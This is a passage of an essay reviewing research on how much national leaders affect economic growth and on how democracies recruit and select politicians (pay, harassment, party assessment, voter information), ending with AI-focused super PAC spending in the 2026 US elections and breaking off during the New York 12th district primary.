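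For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The average change was almost exactly zero, but this isn't evidence against leaders mattering, because death removes good leaders as well as bad ones. The relevant measure is how widely the changes vary. If leaders matter, growth should change more around a death than at other times in the same country, with unusually large rises after some deaths and unusually large falls after others.

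Mozambique had one of the largest changes in growth. Its economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state in 1975. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4% a year. A single case like this could be a coincidence, and growth hardly changed after many of the other leaders' deaths. But across all 57 deaths, the variance of the changes was 31% greater than normal.

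A short formula turns this into the size of a leader's effect. Let *θ* be the extra annual growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six. If the quality of one leader says nothing about the quality of the next, then

*θ* = *σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*),

where *J* is the variance of the changes divided by its normal value (1.31), *T* is the number of years on each side of the death (5), and *σ* is the usual variation in growth from year to year (6 percentage points). This gives about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16% richer after a decade. The result is respectable but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would turn up about 6% of the time by one statistical test and 2% by another.

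The effect came from the autocracies. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, *θ* was about 2.1 points. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.00, the value expected if it made no difference who was in office. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine cases where the country had no political parties, but could not detect one in the fifteen where it did.

Jones and Olken take this to mean that leaders matter where institutions are too weak to constrain them. That is plausible, but democracies also choose their leaders differently and remove bad ones more easily, and the data can't separate these explanations. If parties and voters keep choosing similar people, a death will change little, however powerful the office is. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda has built a theory of unusual leaders on this idea. With only 22 deaths, the study could also have missed a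 modest effect.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

A sudden death may also disrupt a country no matter who takes over, which would make leaders look more important than they are. When Jones and Olken left out the first year or two after each death, they still found an effect among autocrats. Berry and Fowler (2021) avoided the problem in *Leadership or luck?* by using every change of leader instead of only deaths.

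Berry and Fowler began by measuring how much of the variation in economic growth knowing who was in office accounts for. This figure is misleading on its own, because good years tend to come in runs, and a leader whose term coincides with a run will seem to explain it. So they put each country's leaders in a random order, keeping each one's length of service the same, and measured the fit again. Suppose a country grew by 5%, 5% and 1% in three successive years, with one leader in office for the first two years and another for the third. The true order fits perfectly, while the only other possible order, with the two-year leader second, fits badly. This could easily be luck in one country, but luck is a much less likely explanation if the true order fits better across some 150 countries.

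Between 1876 and 2010, the true order of leaders accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth, against an average of 24.4% for the shuffled orders, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the true order. The gap is small partly because shuffled terms still overlap with real ones. After adjusting for that overlap, Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

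Those two estimates are inconsistent. If 24% is a share of the variance, the effect should be nearly 3 points (√0.24 × 6.0), whereas an effect of 1.5 points would explain only about 6% of the variance. The 1.5-point figure is probably safer, since Jones and Olken got the same number with a different method.

Berry and Fowler also split the countries by type of government. The evidence that leaders matter was strong in the 89 countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy, and borderline in the 29 that had always been autocracies. In the 35 that had always been democracies, the true order of leaders fitted the growth data no better than a random order. One reason may be that democracies choose leaders who are more similar in quality. The test compares a country's leaders only with one another, so it would find no difference if they were all equally wise or equally foolish. The results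 for democracies therefore suggest that replacing one elected leader with another usually changes growth little, but they don't show whether those leaders were good or bad.

### Why a good record is weak evidence of skill

Showing that leaders differ does not identify the good ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify them with a method that economists use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They assumed that leaders matter roughly as much as Jones and Olken found. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region at the same time, and with growth under the country's other leaders. Among 646 leaders who had served for at least three years, they found only 44 whose effect could be distinguished from zero. Of those, 26 had raised growth and 18 had lowered it.

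The trouble is that growth depends so much on luck. In their simulations, the true effects of leaders have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and luck in any one year has a standard deviation of 5. Over a four-year term, good and bad luck partly cancel, which brings the second figure down to 2.5. The best estimate of what a leader contributed is then the difference from the country's normal growth multiplied by

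1.5² / (1.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.26.

If a country grows 4 points faster than usual during a leader's term, the best guess is that the leader added about 1 point, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from −1.5 to +3.6. A leader would have to stay in power for eleven years before we should attribute even half of the extra growth to them. This simplified calculation also ignores lasting differences between countries, which make the problem worse, especially for rulers who held power for most of the years with data. In the full simulations, using each leader's average growth as the estimate of their effect produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were identical.

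The list of 44 confirms some reputations, such as those of Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, isn't on it, because China's growth was erratic and also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower is among the 18 who lowered growth, partly because Europe was growing so fast during his presidency. These results may be a reason to doubt the list as well as the reputations. Easterly and Pennings found that the names often change when they use a different source of growth data.

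Voters who judge a president on the economy after one term therefore have very little evidence to go on. Berry and Fowler found the same problem in American football, even though its aim is clear and its results are precise. No coach in National Football League history had a first four seasons good enough to rule out luck. The problem also affects political systems that promote officials for economic growth during their tenure, as China's is often said to do.

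### What a wider spread means for the benevolent strongman

People who hope for a benevolent strongman tend to cite Lee or Deng. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined how typical such rulers are, using 661 autocrats who governed between 1858 and 2010, including some in partly democratic regimes. About 22 of them (3.3%) were apparently good, with growth significantly above average, and about 45 (6.8%) were apparently bad, with growth significantly below it. Chance alone would have produced about 17 (2.5%) of each.

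This count is a little unfair to autocrats, because it compares each one with the average for all countries and years. A ruler who took over a country that had always grown slowly would look bad even if he did nothing wrong. But when Rizio and Skali allowed each country its own trend over time, the result was similar, with 1.8% good and 7.7% bad.

They also argue that even the 22 good autocrats mostly benefited from growth that was already under way, since growth showed no statistically significant rise when they took power. This part of the case is weaker, because their estimates all showed a rise of about 3 to 6 points, though with margins of error too wide to rule out no change.

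Leaders probably vary more in quality under autocracy. Easterly and Pennings put the standard deviation of leaders' effects at 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Berry and Fowler object that with methods of this kind, a run of good years can look like the work of a leader, so the figure for democracies may be too high. Luck also varies more under autocracy, by about 5.0 points a year compared with 2.6 in democracies, so some of autocrats' spectacular successes and failures would have happened under any leader.

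A wider spread in the quality of rulers makes both very good and very bad ones more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers are equally good on average under both systems, but that their quality has a standard deviation of 2 under strongmen and 1 under democracy. If a disastrous ruler is one who falls more than 3 below the average, a strongman has a 6.7% chance of being disastrous and an elected leader about 0.1%. Over five rulers in a row, the chance of at least one disaster is 29% for strongmen and under 1% for elected leaders. Under each system, a ruler is as likely to be more than 3 above the average as more than 3 below it, so brilliant rulers are also far more common among strongmen.

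Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how easily a bad leader can be replaced. An employer who can dismiss new staff after a month may sensibly take on risky candidates, because the bad ones leave and the good ones stay. Autocracies are much less able to do this. In Berry and Fowler's data, the leader changed in 27% of years in stable democracies but in only 5.5% of years in stable autocracies. If advanced AI made lock-in possible, one disastrous ruler would be enough to make the damage permanent.

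Someone who believes that ordinary politics will almost certainly end in an AI catastrophe has a serious argument for preferring the wider spread of outcomes under strongmen, because an average leader would fail anyway and only an exceptional one could succeed. Jones and Olken note that democratic limits might have held back Lee and Deng as well as Machel. But a country that takes this gamble still has to pick the right strongman. A record of high growth is little help in choosing, and Rizio and Skali's count suggests that bad strongmen are more common than good ones.

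An autocracy can succeed without a benevolent ruler. Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which an autocracy's economy grows when a powerful group can remove a ruler who performs badly. Such a ruler has good reason to promote growth whatever his character, but people who want a strongman usually want one whom nobody can remove.

### From economic growth to decisions about AI

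These studies are about economic growth, which results from millions of decisions, mostly made outside government. A government may have to decide only once whether to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Researchers can average growth over many years and leaders, but they can't do that for a rare decision. Even armed conflicts, which are more common than decisions about a radically new technology, may be too rare to study this way. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died, but they warn that their sample may have included too few conflicts to reveal an effect.

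Growth is also a poor measure of several of the five qualities of good leadership. A leader can raise growth by ignoring a danger that will arrive after the next election, and national accounts don't record the catastrophes a leader prevents. Easterly and Pennings admit that their method would undervalue people such as Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently.

The best reply is that growth is a very demanding test. As Jones and Olken point out, it is much more plausible that leaders influence particular policies than a whole economy. If leaders can affect growth, they can probably affect policy too. Berry and Fowler's results for American state governors support this. They found no sign that who was governor affected income or employment, but it did affect how much revenue the state raised, how much federal aid it received and how much property crime it had. Differences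 between Republicans and Democrats did not explain these effects.

However, control over a policy doesn't guarantee an effect. American mayors appoint police chiefs, yet Berry and Fowler found no evidence that mayors affect crime. They also studied the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies and found a clear effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash the company held. This finding offers little reassurance about the heads of AI companies, because the nine outcomes were measures such as investment and return on assets, and none resembles a decision to release a powerful model.

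A leader's influence on AI therefore depends largely on how freely they can act on it. President Trump called off his order on AI testing in May 2026 and signed a revised one in June, and neither step needed a vote in Congress. An elected president may have much more freedom on AI than the results for growth in democracies suggest.

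## Who decides to stand for office

Voters can give that freedom only to people who stand for election, and few ever do. Madison reasoned that a large country has more suitable people to choose from for each seat, but this helps voters only if some of those people stand.

In economists' early models of elections, the candidates were two fixed parties that cared only about winning and promised whatever the middle voter wanted. Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, and Besley and Coate (1995), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, independently replaced the parties with citizens. In their models, anybody may stand, at a cost. No campaign promise can bind the winner, so she does what she personally prefers, and a great deal therefore depends on who stands.

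The number of candidates depends on what office is worth. Suppose a campaign costs 5 and a centrist is standing unopposed. A second citizen with the same views would win half the time. If office is worth 8, she would be 1 worse off on average by standing (8/2 − 5), so she stays out. If office is worth 12, she would be 1 better off, so she stands. Osborne and Slivinski show that a candidate can run unopposed only if office is worth no more than twice the cost of a campaign. Office may be worth this little in small Italian towns. *Pay Incentives in Politics* (Cerqua, Nocito and Pinto, 2024) reports that in 2021 seven of them held no election because nobody stood, and 217 others had a single candidate.

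Besley and Coate find that competition tends to bring more altruistic people into office. They are less confident that it brings in the most competent people, and later work on their idea has mostly examined whether it does.

### What able people give up

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, argue that able people have more to lose by entering politics. Let *P* be a person's chance of winning, *w* the pay, *v* the personal value of holding office (in money), *m* what the person would earn outside politics, and *c* the cost of campaigning. Someone who stands can expect *P*(*w* + *v*) + (1 − *P*)*m* − *c*, and someone who doesn't stand gets *m*. Standing is therefore worthwhile if

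*P*(*w* + *v* − *m*) > *c*.

In words, the chance of winning, times the gain from winning, must exceed the cost of the campaign.

Suppose that office pays 100 and a campaign costs 5. An able person who earns 150 and has a 50% chance of winning will stand only if *v*, the value she places on holding office apart from the pay, is above 60. A less able person who earns 60 and has a 25% chance would give up much less income by winning, so he will stand as long as his *v* is above −20, even if he finds office mildly unpleasant.

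This is adverse selection, a process that attracts less suitable candidates more strongly than more suitable ones. Dishonesty has a similar effect. If the person earning 150 expected to take 70 in bribes, she would stand even if she placed no value on office itself. Voters may understand this and still end up with a bad politician, because the better candidates didn't stand.

Caselli and Morelli cite a case from New York, where the long-serving congressman Barber Conable announced his retirement in 1984. The political scientists Linda Fowler and Robert McClure interviewed the state legislators, officials and businesspeople who could credibly have run for his seat. They each decided against it, some partly because of the salary and the cost of living in Washington. Their decisions left the race open to an extremist they would probably have beaten.

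The same calculation may keep people who understand AI out of Congress. A US senator earns $174,000 a year. A researcher earning $1 million at an AI company would give up $826,000 a year to become a senator, so the non-financial rewards would have to be worth more than that to her, even if the campaign were free and victory certain. Few politicians seem to value office that highly. Dal Bó and Finan report an estimate, based on the career decisions of members of Congress, that the non-financial rewards are worth a little over $200,000 a year to a senator and $20,000 to $35,000 to a member of the House, in 1995 dollars, or roughly double that in today's dollars. People who are already rich may not care about the pay, but it would also be a problem if a legislature got its technical knowledge only from them.

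Public spirit isn't always enough to make good people stand for office. People who want good government for its own sake also get it if another good person takes the job, so each may wait for someone else to volunteer. For example, a sports club with ten honest bookkeepers can still have trouble finding a treasurer.

### When the better candidates run

The less able person in the example stands because he gives up little by doing so. If both people earned the same outside politics, the one with the better chance of winning would be more eager to stand. Whether better people run therefore depends on how much more they would give up than less able people. Dal Bó and Finan show this with a model.

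In the model, each of two parties draws one possible candidate at random. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the parties are equally popular, and office is worth 4. Each candidate knows their own quality but not their opponent's, and if both stand, the better one wins.

In the first case, running costs everybody 1, and people stand if their quality is at least 2.5. Somebody at 2.5 wins only when the opponent stays out, which happens a quarter of the time. Winning is worth 4, so their expected gain is 1, which just covers the cost. The average candidate has a quality of 6.25, higher than the population's average of 5.

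Now suppose that what a person gives up equals their quality, so somebody of quality 7 gives up 7. Everybody above 4 stays out, because they would lose more than they gained even if they were certain to win. Everybody below 4 stands, and the average candidate has a quality of 2.

Improving the quality of candidates requires opposite policies in the two cases. If the value of office rises from 4 to 5, average quality falls to 6 in the first case, because weaker candidates now find it worthwhile to run despite a small chance of winning. In the second case, average quality rises to 2.5. Dal Bó and Finan suggest that the second case fits competence, which usually raises what people earn in the market, and the first fits honesty, which may not. Higher pay might then make candidates more competent but no more honest, or even less honest.

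### The Swedish population study

Testing these ideas requires data on the ability and schooling of both candidates and people who never stood. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses such data from Sweden, linking every candidate for parliament and municipal councils from 1982 to 2010, more than 200,000 people, to official records on the whole adult population.

The study used four measures of ability. Two came from the tests that nearly all Swedish men once took at 18 or 19 for military service. One was a written intelligence test, and the other was an interview in which a psychologist assessed traits such as perseverance, taking responsibility and coping with stress. The army used the interview to pick possible officers. The third measure was years of education. The fourth was how much more a person earned than people of the same sex and similar age, education,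 type of work and municipality, leaving out years spent as a full-time politician. The table gives the averages. The test scores cover only men born from 1951 to 1980.

| | Intelligence (1–9) | Leadership (1–9) | Earnings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.55 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.97 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1.33 |

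The politicians are above the population on every measure, and the gap is larger for higher offices. Adverse selection would have put them below the population. In a comparison for 2011, mayors had the same test scores as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned about 50% more. Doctors were more intelligent than any group of politicians.

To test whether the politicians simply came from privileged families, Dal Bó and colleagues compared them with their siblings. The gap between councillors and their siblings was 70–78% as large as the gap between councillors and the population. The councillors' fathers had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as other people's fathers. Members of parliament came from somewhat better-off families, but not as well-off as the families of doctors or the heads of large companies.

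A country that wants able politicians might still have to accept fewer from poor families, because test scores in Sweden rise with parents' income. But the trade-off turned out to be weak. Councils in which the higher social classes were over-represented by one standard deviation more had intelligence scores only 0.15 standard deviations higher, and the link with leadership was weaker still. Every class contains plenty of able people, and the politicians from poorer families were the more exceptional. Councillors whose fathers were in the bottom quarter by income beat others from the same background by 0.50 standard deviations in intelligence. For the top quarter the figure was 0.39. (Representation was less even in other ways. Only a quarter of mayors were women, and under 3% were born abroad, compared with about 14% of the population.)

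These results are consistent with the decision rule, because able people in Sweden give up very little by standing for office. A council seat is a spare-time activity, so councillors keep their jobs and *m* nearly drops out of the sum. The vast majority spend less than $600 on their own campaigns, and the party or donors usually pay for that. Mayors have to give up their jobs, but a mayor's pay is typically in the top 5% of Swedish earnings. Money still had some influence, as the leading candidates were more able where the mayor's pay was higher relative to local earnings. Yet even parties with almost no chance of appointing the mayor had councillors of well above average ability, and Dal Bó and colleagues infer that many Swedes simply want to serve.

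Much of the rise down the table also comes from how parties rank their candidates. The clearest evidence about who decides to stand is the row for losing candidates, who were only slightly better than the population.

The study shows that a democracy can have able politicians from all backgrounds. It provides much less evidence about whether they are good in the other senses. The intelligence test may be some evidence of accurate beliefs, and the interview of skill in carrying out decisions, but neither measures concern for the general good or restraint in using power. Brazil may be a warning, since Britto and colleagues (2024) found that people there with a criminal background are more likely than others both to run for office and to win it.

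### What happens when pay rises

Brazil also provides the most direct test of whether outside earnings keep people out of politics. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2024) compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers at other firms who kept theirs. Losing a job made people 6% more likely to run for the local council at the next election, and up to 28% more likely at the two after that. The effect was largest among those who stood to lose the most income, and larger in towns that could pay councillors more.

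Layoffs drew people into politics who were better educated and had earned more than those who would have run anyway. This fits the argument about adverse selection, that good jobs keep able people out of politics. Among better-educated workers, being entitled to unemployment benefit raised candidacies by 13%, probably because they could afford to put off looking for work and so had time to run.

A government could attract more able candidates by raising politicians' pay. In the numerical example, suppose that able and less able people are equally numerous, and that in both groups the personal value of office follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. At a salary of 100, about 12% of the able and 66% of the less able stand, so 15% of candidates are able. At a salary of 150, 42% and 92% stand, so 31% of candidates are able. (This ignores that more candidates would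 lower everybody's chances.) However high the salary, able people never make up more than half of the candidates, which is their share of the population. Higher pay can remove a bias against able people, but parties and voters still have to select them.

The most convincing studies use laws that tie politicians' pay to population. Italian towns with just over 5,000 inhabitants pay their mayors more than towns just under that size, though the towns are otherwise much alike. Gagliarducci and Nannicini found that the better-paid mayors were better educated and cut taxes and day-to-day spending without cutting investment. Most of this came from the selection of better candidates, and little from the mayors' wish to keep a well-paid job. In Brazil, where the law caps councillors' pay according to population, 20% more pay brought candidates with only about 0.2 more years of schooling.

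Other studies found that pay had less effect. Caria, Cerina and Nieddu, in *Choosing not to lead*, studied Italian towns under an older system in which councils chose the mayor. Higher pay produced better-educated councillors but not better-educated mayors. Mayors had almost two years more schooling than the typical councillor where councils were badly paid, but this difference disappeared where they were well paid. When Finland raised the pay of its members of parliament by 35% in 2000, the share of highly educated candidates rose among women but not among men. Hoffman and Lyons (2013), in *Do Higher Salaries Lead to Higher Performance?*, studied American state politicians over sixty years and found that salary had no effect on their quality or on corruption.

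In the European Parliament, higher pay may have lowered the quality of members. Some members had earned up to ten times as much as others until a new law equalised their salaries. *Does Better Pay Make Better Politicians?* reports that after a rise more members ran for re-election, but those elected had attended weaker universities and worked no harder. According to Dal Bó and Finan, the rise encouraged members with degrees from weaker universities to run again but made no difference to those with degrees from the best ones. Another study of the same reform used other measures of quality and found no significant change.

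The newest large test comes from Italy, where the government raised local politicians' pay at the end of 2021, often by more than 50%. The monthly salary of a mayor in a town of 2,500 people rose from €1,952 to €3,036. Cerqua and colleagues compared towns that voted after the reform with similar towns that had voted just before it. More newcomers stood, though only from 2023, and the education and occupations of the winners did not improve overall. In the poorer towns, councillors became less educated. Rich and poor towns of equal size paid the same new salary, so it was most tempting where other jobs paid worst. It seems to have attracted people with few alternatives.

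On this evidence, a country that pays its politicians much less than able people can earn elsewhere should probably pay them more, but should expect modest results. Nearly all the studies measure politicians' quality by education, which is a rough guide. In Sweden, the correlation between years of schooling and the leadership score was only 0.30. None of the studies shows that higher pay attracts people who care more about the public.

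The source of the money also matters. When Brazilian towns received larger transfers from the federal government, corruption rose and the candidates for mayor were less educated. Dal Bó and Finan take this as a sign that chances to steal attract the wrong people. In India, a new payment system cut theft from two welfare programmes by about 40%, and villages with the system elected less educated council heads. Dal Bó and Finan cite the Indian study as similar, but it seems to suggest the opposite.

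### Threats and harassment

Besley and Coate noted in 1995 that the cost of standing might include "the disutility of being in the public eye". That cost has become much more serious. In a survey published in 2024 by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, more than 40% of state legislators said they had experienced threats or attacks in the previous three years. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband at their home.

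Abuse during a campaign raises *c*, and abuse in office lowers *v*, which does more to worsen the mix of candidates. Suppose, in the same example and with pay back at 100, that threats make office worth 20 less to everybody. The share of able people who stand falls from 12% to 5%, while the share of less able people who stand falls from 66% to 50%. The proportional fall is larger among able people because they were already closer to staying out.

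The political scientist Sandra Håkansson found in a 2021 study that female politicians in Sweden suffer more abuse than male ones, especially among mayors. This may be one reason so few Swedish mayors are women.

Criminals may single out honest politicians. Caselli and Morelli point to research on pressure groups that punish good politicians with violence, and observe that no salary will make up for a risk of death. The economist Gianmarco Daniele and others have documented attacks on Italian local politicians, and Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that criminal organisations attack better-paid Italian mayors more often. This is probably because well-paid mayors are harder to bribe. A government that raises pay to attract honest people may therefore have to protect them too.

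### Why a poor field can last

The personal value of office also depends on who else holds it. Few people are proud to join a parliament that the public despises, and a competent minister achieves little among incompetent colleagues. Employers may be less keen to hire former politicians if most of them were bad. Caselli and Morelli show that two countries with identical laws can therefore end up with very different politicians.

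Suppose the value of office to able people equals the percentage of current politicians who are able, and they stand only if that value is above 60. If 80% of politicians are able, other able people stand and help keep the standard high, but if only 30% are, they stay away. A country can remain in either condition indefinitely.

Bad politicians may also have reasons to hold down official salaries or leave the civil service in a poor state, since both make office less attractive to rivals who would beat them. Caselli and Morelli note that American state legislators' salaries changed in only 41% of the years they examined, though voters' dislike of politicians who raise their own pay would explain that just as well.

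To escape bad leadership, a country would need many good people to enter politics at about the same time, since one newcomer changes little. This is difficult when each election fills only some of the offices. But staggered elections also protect a country that already has good politicians, because one bad election replaces only a few of them.

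## How parties, voters and campaign money choose among candidates

Voters never get to consider most of the people who would like to hold office. In most democracies, each party decides who may stand under its name, and voters then choose among the parties' candidates. In the United States, voters also do much of the choosing of each party's candidates, in primary elections held months before the general election.

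Party officials, primary voters and general-election voters have different information about candidates. Party officials can interview applicants, check their records and watch them perform set tasks, but they may prefer a loyal applicant to a capable one. Primary voters choose among members of one party, so the party label doesn't help them and they must rely on records, endorsements and advertising. In a general election, voters can use the label to predict roughly how a candidate will vote in parliament, but they learn little from it about the candidate's judgement or honesty. Nobody can see how a candidate would use the office unless he or she already holds it.

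### A job assessment for would-be MPs

British parties choose parliamentary candidates in two steps. The national party approves a list of people, and local members then pick one. After the Conservatives lost the 2001 election, the psychologist Jo Silvester and the party's head of candidates, Christina Dykes, redesigned the first step to resemble recruitment in large companies.

For *Selecting political candidates*, Silvester and Dykes (2007) first asked MPs, party workers and volunteers what a good MP does. They drew six competencies from the answers: communication, intellectual skills, relating to people, leading and motivating, resilience and drive, and political conviction. Applicants then spent a day with four trained assessors, two of whom were MPs. The applicants gave an impromptu speech, worked on a political problem in a group, answered questions about their past behaviour, and had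 50 minutes to deal with the sort of dilemmas MPs face. They also took a written test of critical thinking, covering drawing inferences, spotting assumptions and weighing arguments.

Of the first 415 people assessed, 106 ran in the 2005 election. The local party members who picked them had not seen their scores. Silvester and Dykes compared the scores with each candidate's share of the vote and with the swing, the change in the party's share in that seat since 2001. The swing is the fairer measure because parties tend to run newcomers in unwinnable seats.

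Scores on the critical thinking test correlated at 0.45 with the swing and at 0.26 with the share of the vote, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The test could therefore account for about a fifth of the differences in swing, which is a lot for a written test. The total score on the other exercises correlated with the swing at only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences.

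The result for critical thinking is fragile because fewer than 60 of the 106 candidates had a usable test score, and the link appeared in the Midlands and the south of England but not in the north. People who failed the assessment never stood for election, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse.

A bigger problem is that the study measured success at winning votes. Silvester and Dykes acknowledge that this may not predict how well somebody does the job, and that some highly intelligent leaders have been amoral and dangerous. In *Recruiting politicians*, Silvester (2012) suggests that it may matter more why a person wants power, and whether they mean to use it for themselves or for others. She designed a similar assessment for the Liberal Democrats, and in one exercise applicants described their values and how these affected their political work. An ambitious applicant can prepare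 a good answer, so vetting for character needs other methods.

### More say for voters in Sierra Leone

Even a party that assesses people well may choose somebody its voters don't want. In many countries, a few officials or members choose the candidate. In Britain in the 1980s, an average of about 40 Labour members picked the party's candidate in each constituency, for some 70,000 constituents. Giving voters more say might produce candidates they like better, but also worse ones if voters know less than officials do.

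Casey, Kamara and Meriggi (2021), in *An Experiment in Candidate Selection*, ran an experiment on how parties choose candidates with both main parties in Sierra Leone before the 2018 parliamentary elections. Each party named 46 constituencies where it was willing to experiment, and the researchers chose 23 of them at random. There, would-be candidates debated in front of party officials and residents, and radio stations broadcast the debate. Pollsters then asked a representative sample of local voters whom they preferred and gave the officials a one-page report, which they were free to ignore.

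Officials nominated the voters' favourite 38% of the time under the usual procedure and 61% of the time with the debates and polls. Each race had only about four contenders, so choosing at random would have picked the favourite 25% of the time. Casey and colleagues estimate that the new procedure changed the nominee in 11 races and, because many of these were safe seats, changed who entered parliament in six of them.

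Officials and voters wanted similar things, though the researchers had expected them to differ. Both groups preferred people who had done more for the area, for example by getting a bridge built or classrooms repaired, and people who were more conscientious, which the researchers measured by how carefully each contender handled a refund of travel expenses. The officials had mostly misjudged their voters. Nine in ten believed that local voters shared their own first choice, but this was true only about half the time. In a third of the races, none of the officials surveyed could name the voters' favourite.

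The nominees chosen under the new procedure had better records of local projects. They may also have been more conscientious, though that estimate is imprecise. This is good evidence that poor and often unschooled voters can choose well when they have information. It may not carry over to AI, because voters can't observe whether a candidate understands a new technology as directly as they can see a local project such as a bridge.

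The experiment probably also benefited from polling a cross-section of all registered voters, whereas an American primary attracts the most committed, who may prefer more extreme candidates. American primaries still seem to have some of the same benefits. The political scientists Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder, cited by Casey and colleagues, found that primaries help competent candidates win in safe seats where no incumbent is standing.

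### Test scores of Finnish candidates

In Finland, voters choose between individuals at the general election itself. Each voter writes one candidate's number on the ballot. The total vote for a party's candidates determines how many seats the party gets, and those seats go to its candidates with the most votes. Parties nearly always list their candidates alphabetically, so the order doesn't show voters whom the party prefers. Researchers can therefore see how much of the selection happens before the vote and how much happens in it.

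*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) matched Finnish army test results to candidates in six rounds of municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. The army tests conscripts, who make up about 80% of men, at around age 18. They take three reasoning tests and say whether they agree with 218 statements about themselves. The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations.

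| | Losing candidates compared with other men | Winners compared with losing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Wish to lead | +0.34 | +0.10 |
| Energy | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Thinking ahead | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Dutifulness | +0.24 | +0.16 |

Of these traits, dutifulness is the closest to honesty. One of the questions was whether the person would return the extra money if a shop gave him too much change. Candidates were more dutiful than other men, and voters favoured the more dutiful candidates. Thinking ahead, the trait closest to weighing the long term, made almost no difference to who stood, but voters favoured candidates who did more of it.

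The first column combines people's decisions to stand with the parties' decisions to accept them, and the data can't separate the two. Together, these decisions exclude far more people than the election does. In 2017 the average municipality had about 14,200 people eligible to stand, and 250 of them did.

The overall effect is moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average councillor was more dutiful than about two-thirds of men. Selection was stronger in national politics, where the average member of parliament was more dutiful than about four-fifths of men.

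Voters had never seen the scores, so they must have responded to something associated with them, such as education, occupation or reputation, or simply to better campaigning. The wish to lead may have helped candidates only indirectly, since among those with similar scores on the other tests, candidates keener to lead were no more likely to win. More dutiful candidates still had an advantage in the same kind of comparison.

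Selection for intelligence was about as strong in Finland as in Sweden, where parties have much more control over which of their candidates get elected. Finland therefore doesn't seem to have lost anything by leaving the choice to voters. But the tests cover only men, and the personality scores depend on what 18-year-olds said about themselves, so a dishonest one could have claimed to be honest.

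### What the two AI networks want

In the United States, wealthy outsiders also try to influence which candidates win, mostly through political committees called super PACs. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allows super PACs to raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with the campaign, so it buys its own ads. Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily over AI in the 2026 elections.

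The super PAC network Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the largest investors in AI companies, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The network wants politicians who will pass a single national AI law to replace differing state laws. It says this law should protect children and communities, create jobs and ensure that America beats China. Zac Moffatt, one of its leaders, called the people it supports "pro-innovation candidates" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

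Public First says it represents voters who worry about what AI will do to "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy", as quoted in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. It supports candidates who want more government oversight. One of its groups, Public First Action, had raised $80 million when Scripps News looked at the figures, half of it from Anthropic. Other donors are anonymous. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they are independent of the networks.

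Each network defines a good leader on AI mainly by policy position. A candidate can satisfy either network by taking its side on state laws, without having accurate beliefs about AI or showing any restraint in using power.

### Advertisements that don't mention AI

The networks' advertisements rarely revealed their purpose. One praised Val Hoyle, a Democrat from Oregon, for "standing up to big pharma". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked super PACs with names like Defending Our Values PAC spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates for Congress in Texas, and that their advertisements didn't mention AI. The messages also varied by audience, with Democrats hearing that a candidate would stand up to President Trump and Republicans hearing that Trump had endorsed one, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

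This makes sense for the donors, who need their candidate to win and so pay for whatever message wins votes. Few votes depend on who regulates AI, and the candidate will still know who paid. But the donors are choosing candidates for their views on AI, while voters choose among them for other reasons. The advertising can change who wins without giving voters any information about AI.

### The New York primary

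The most expensive test was in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against him.

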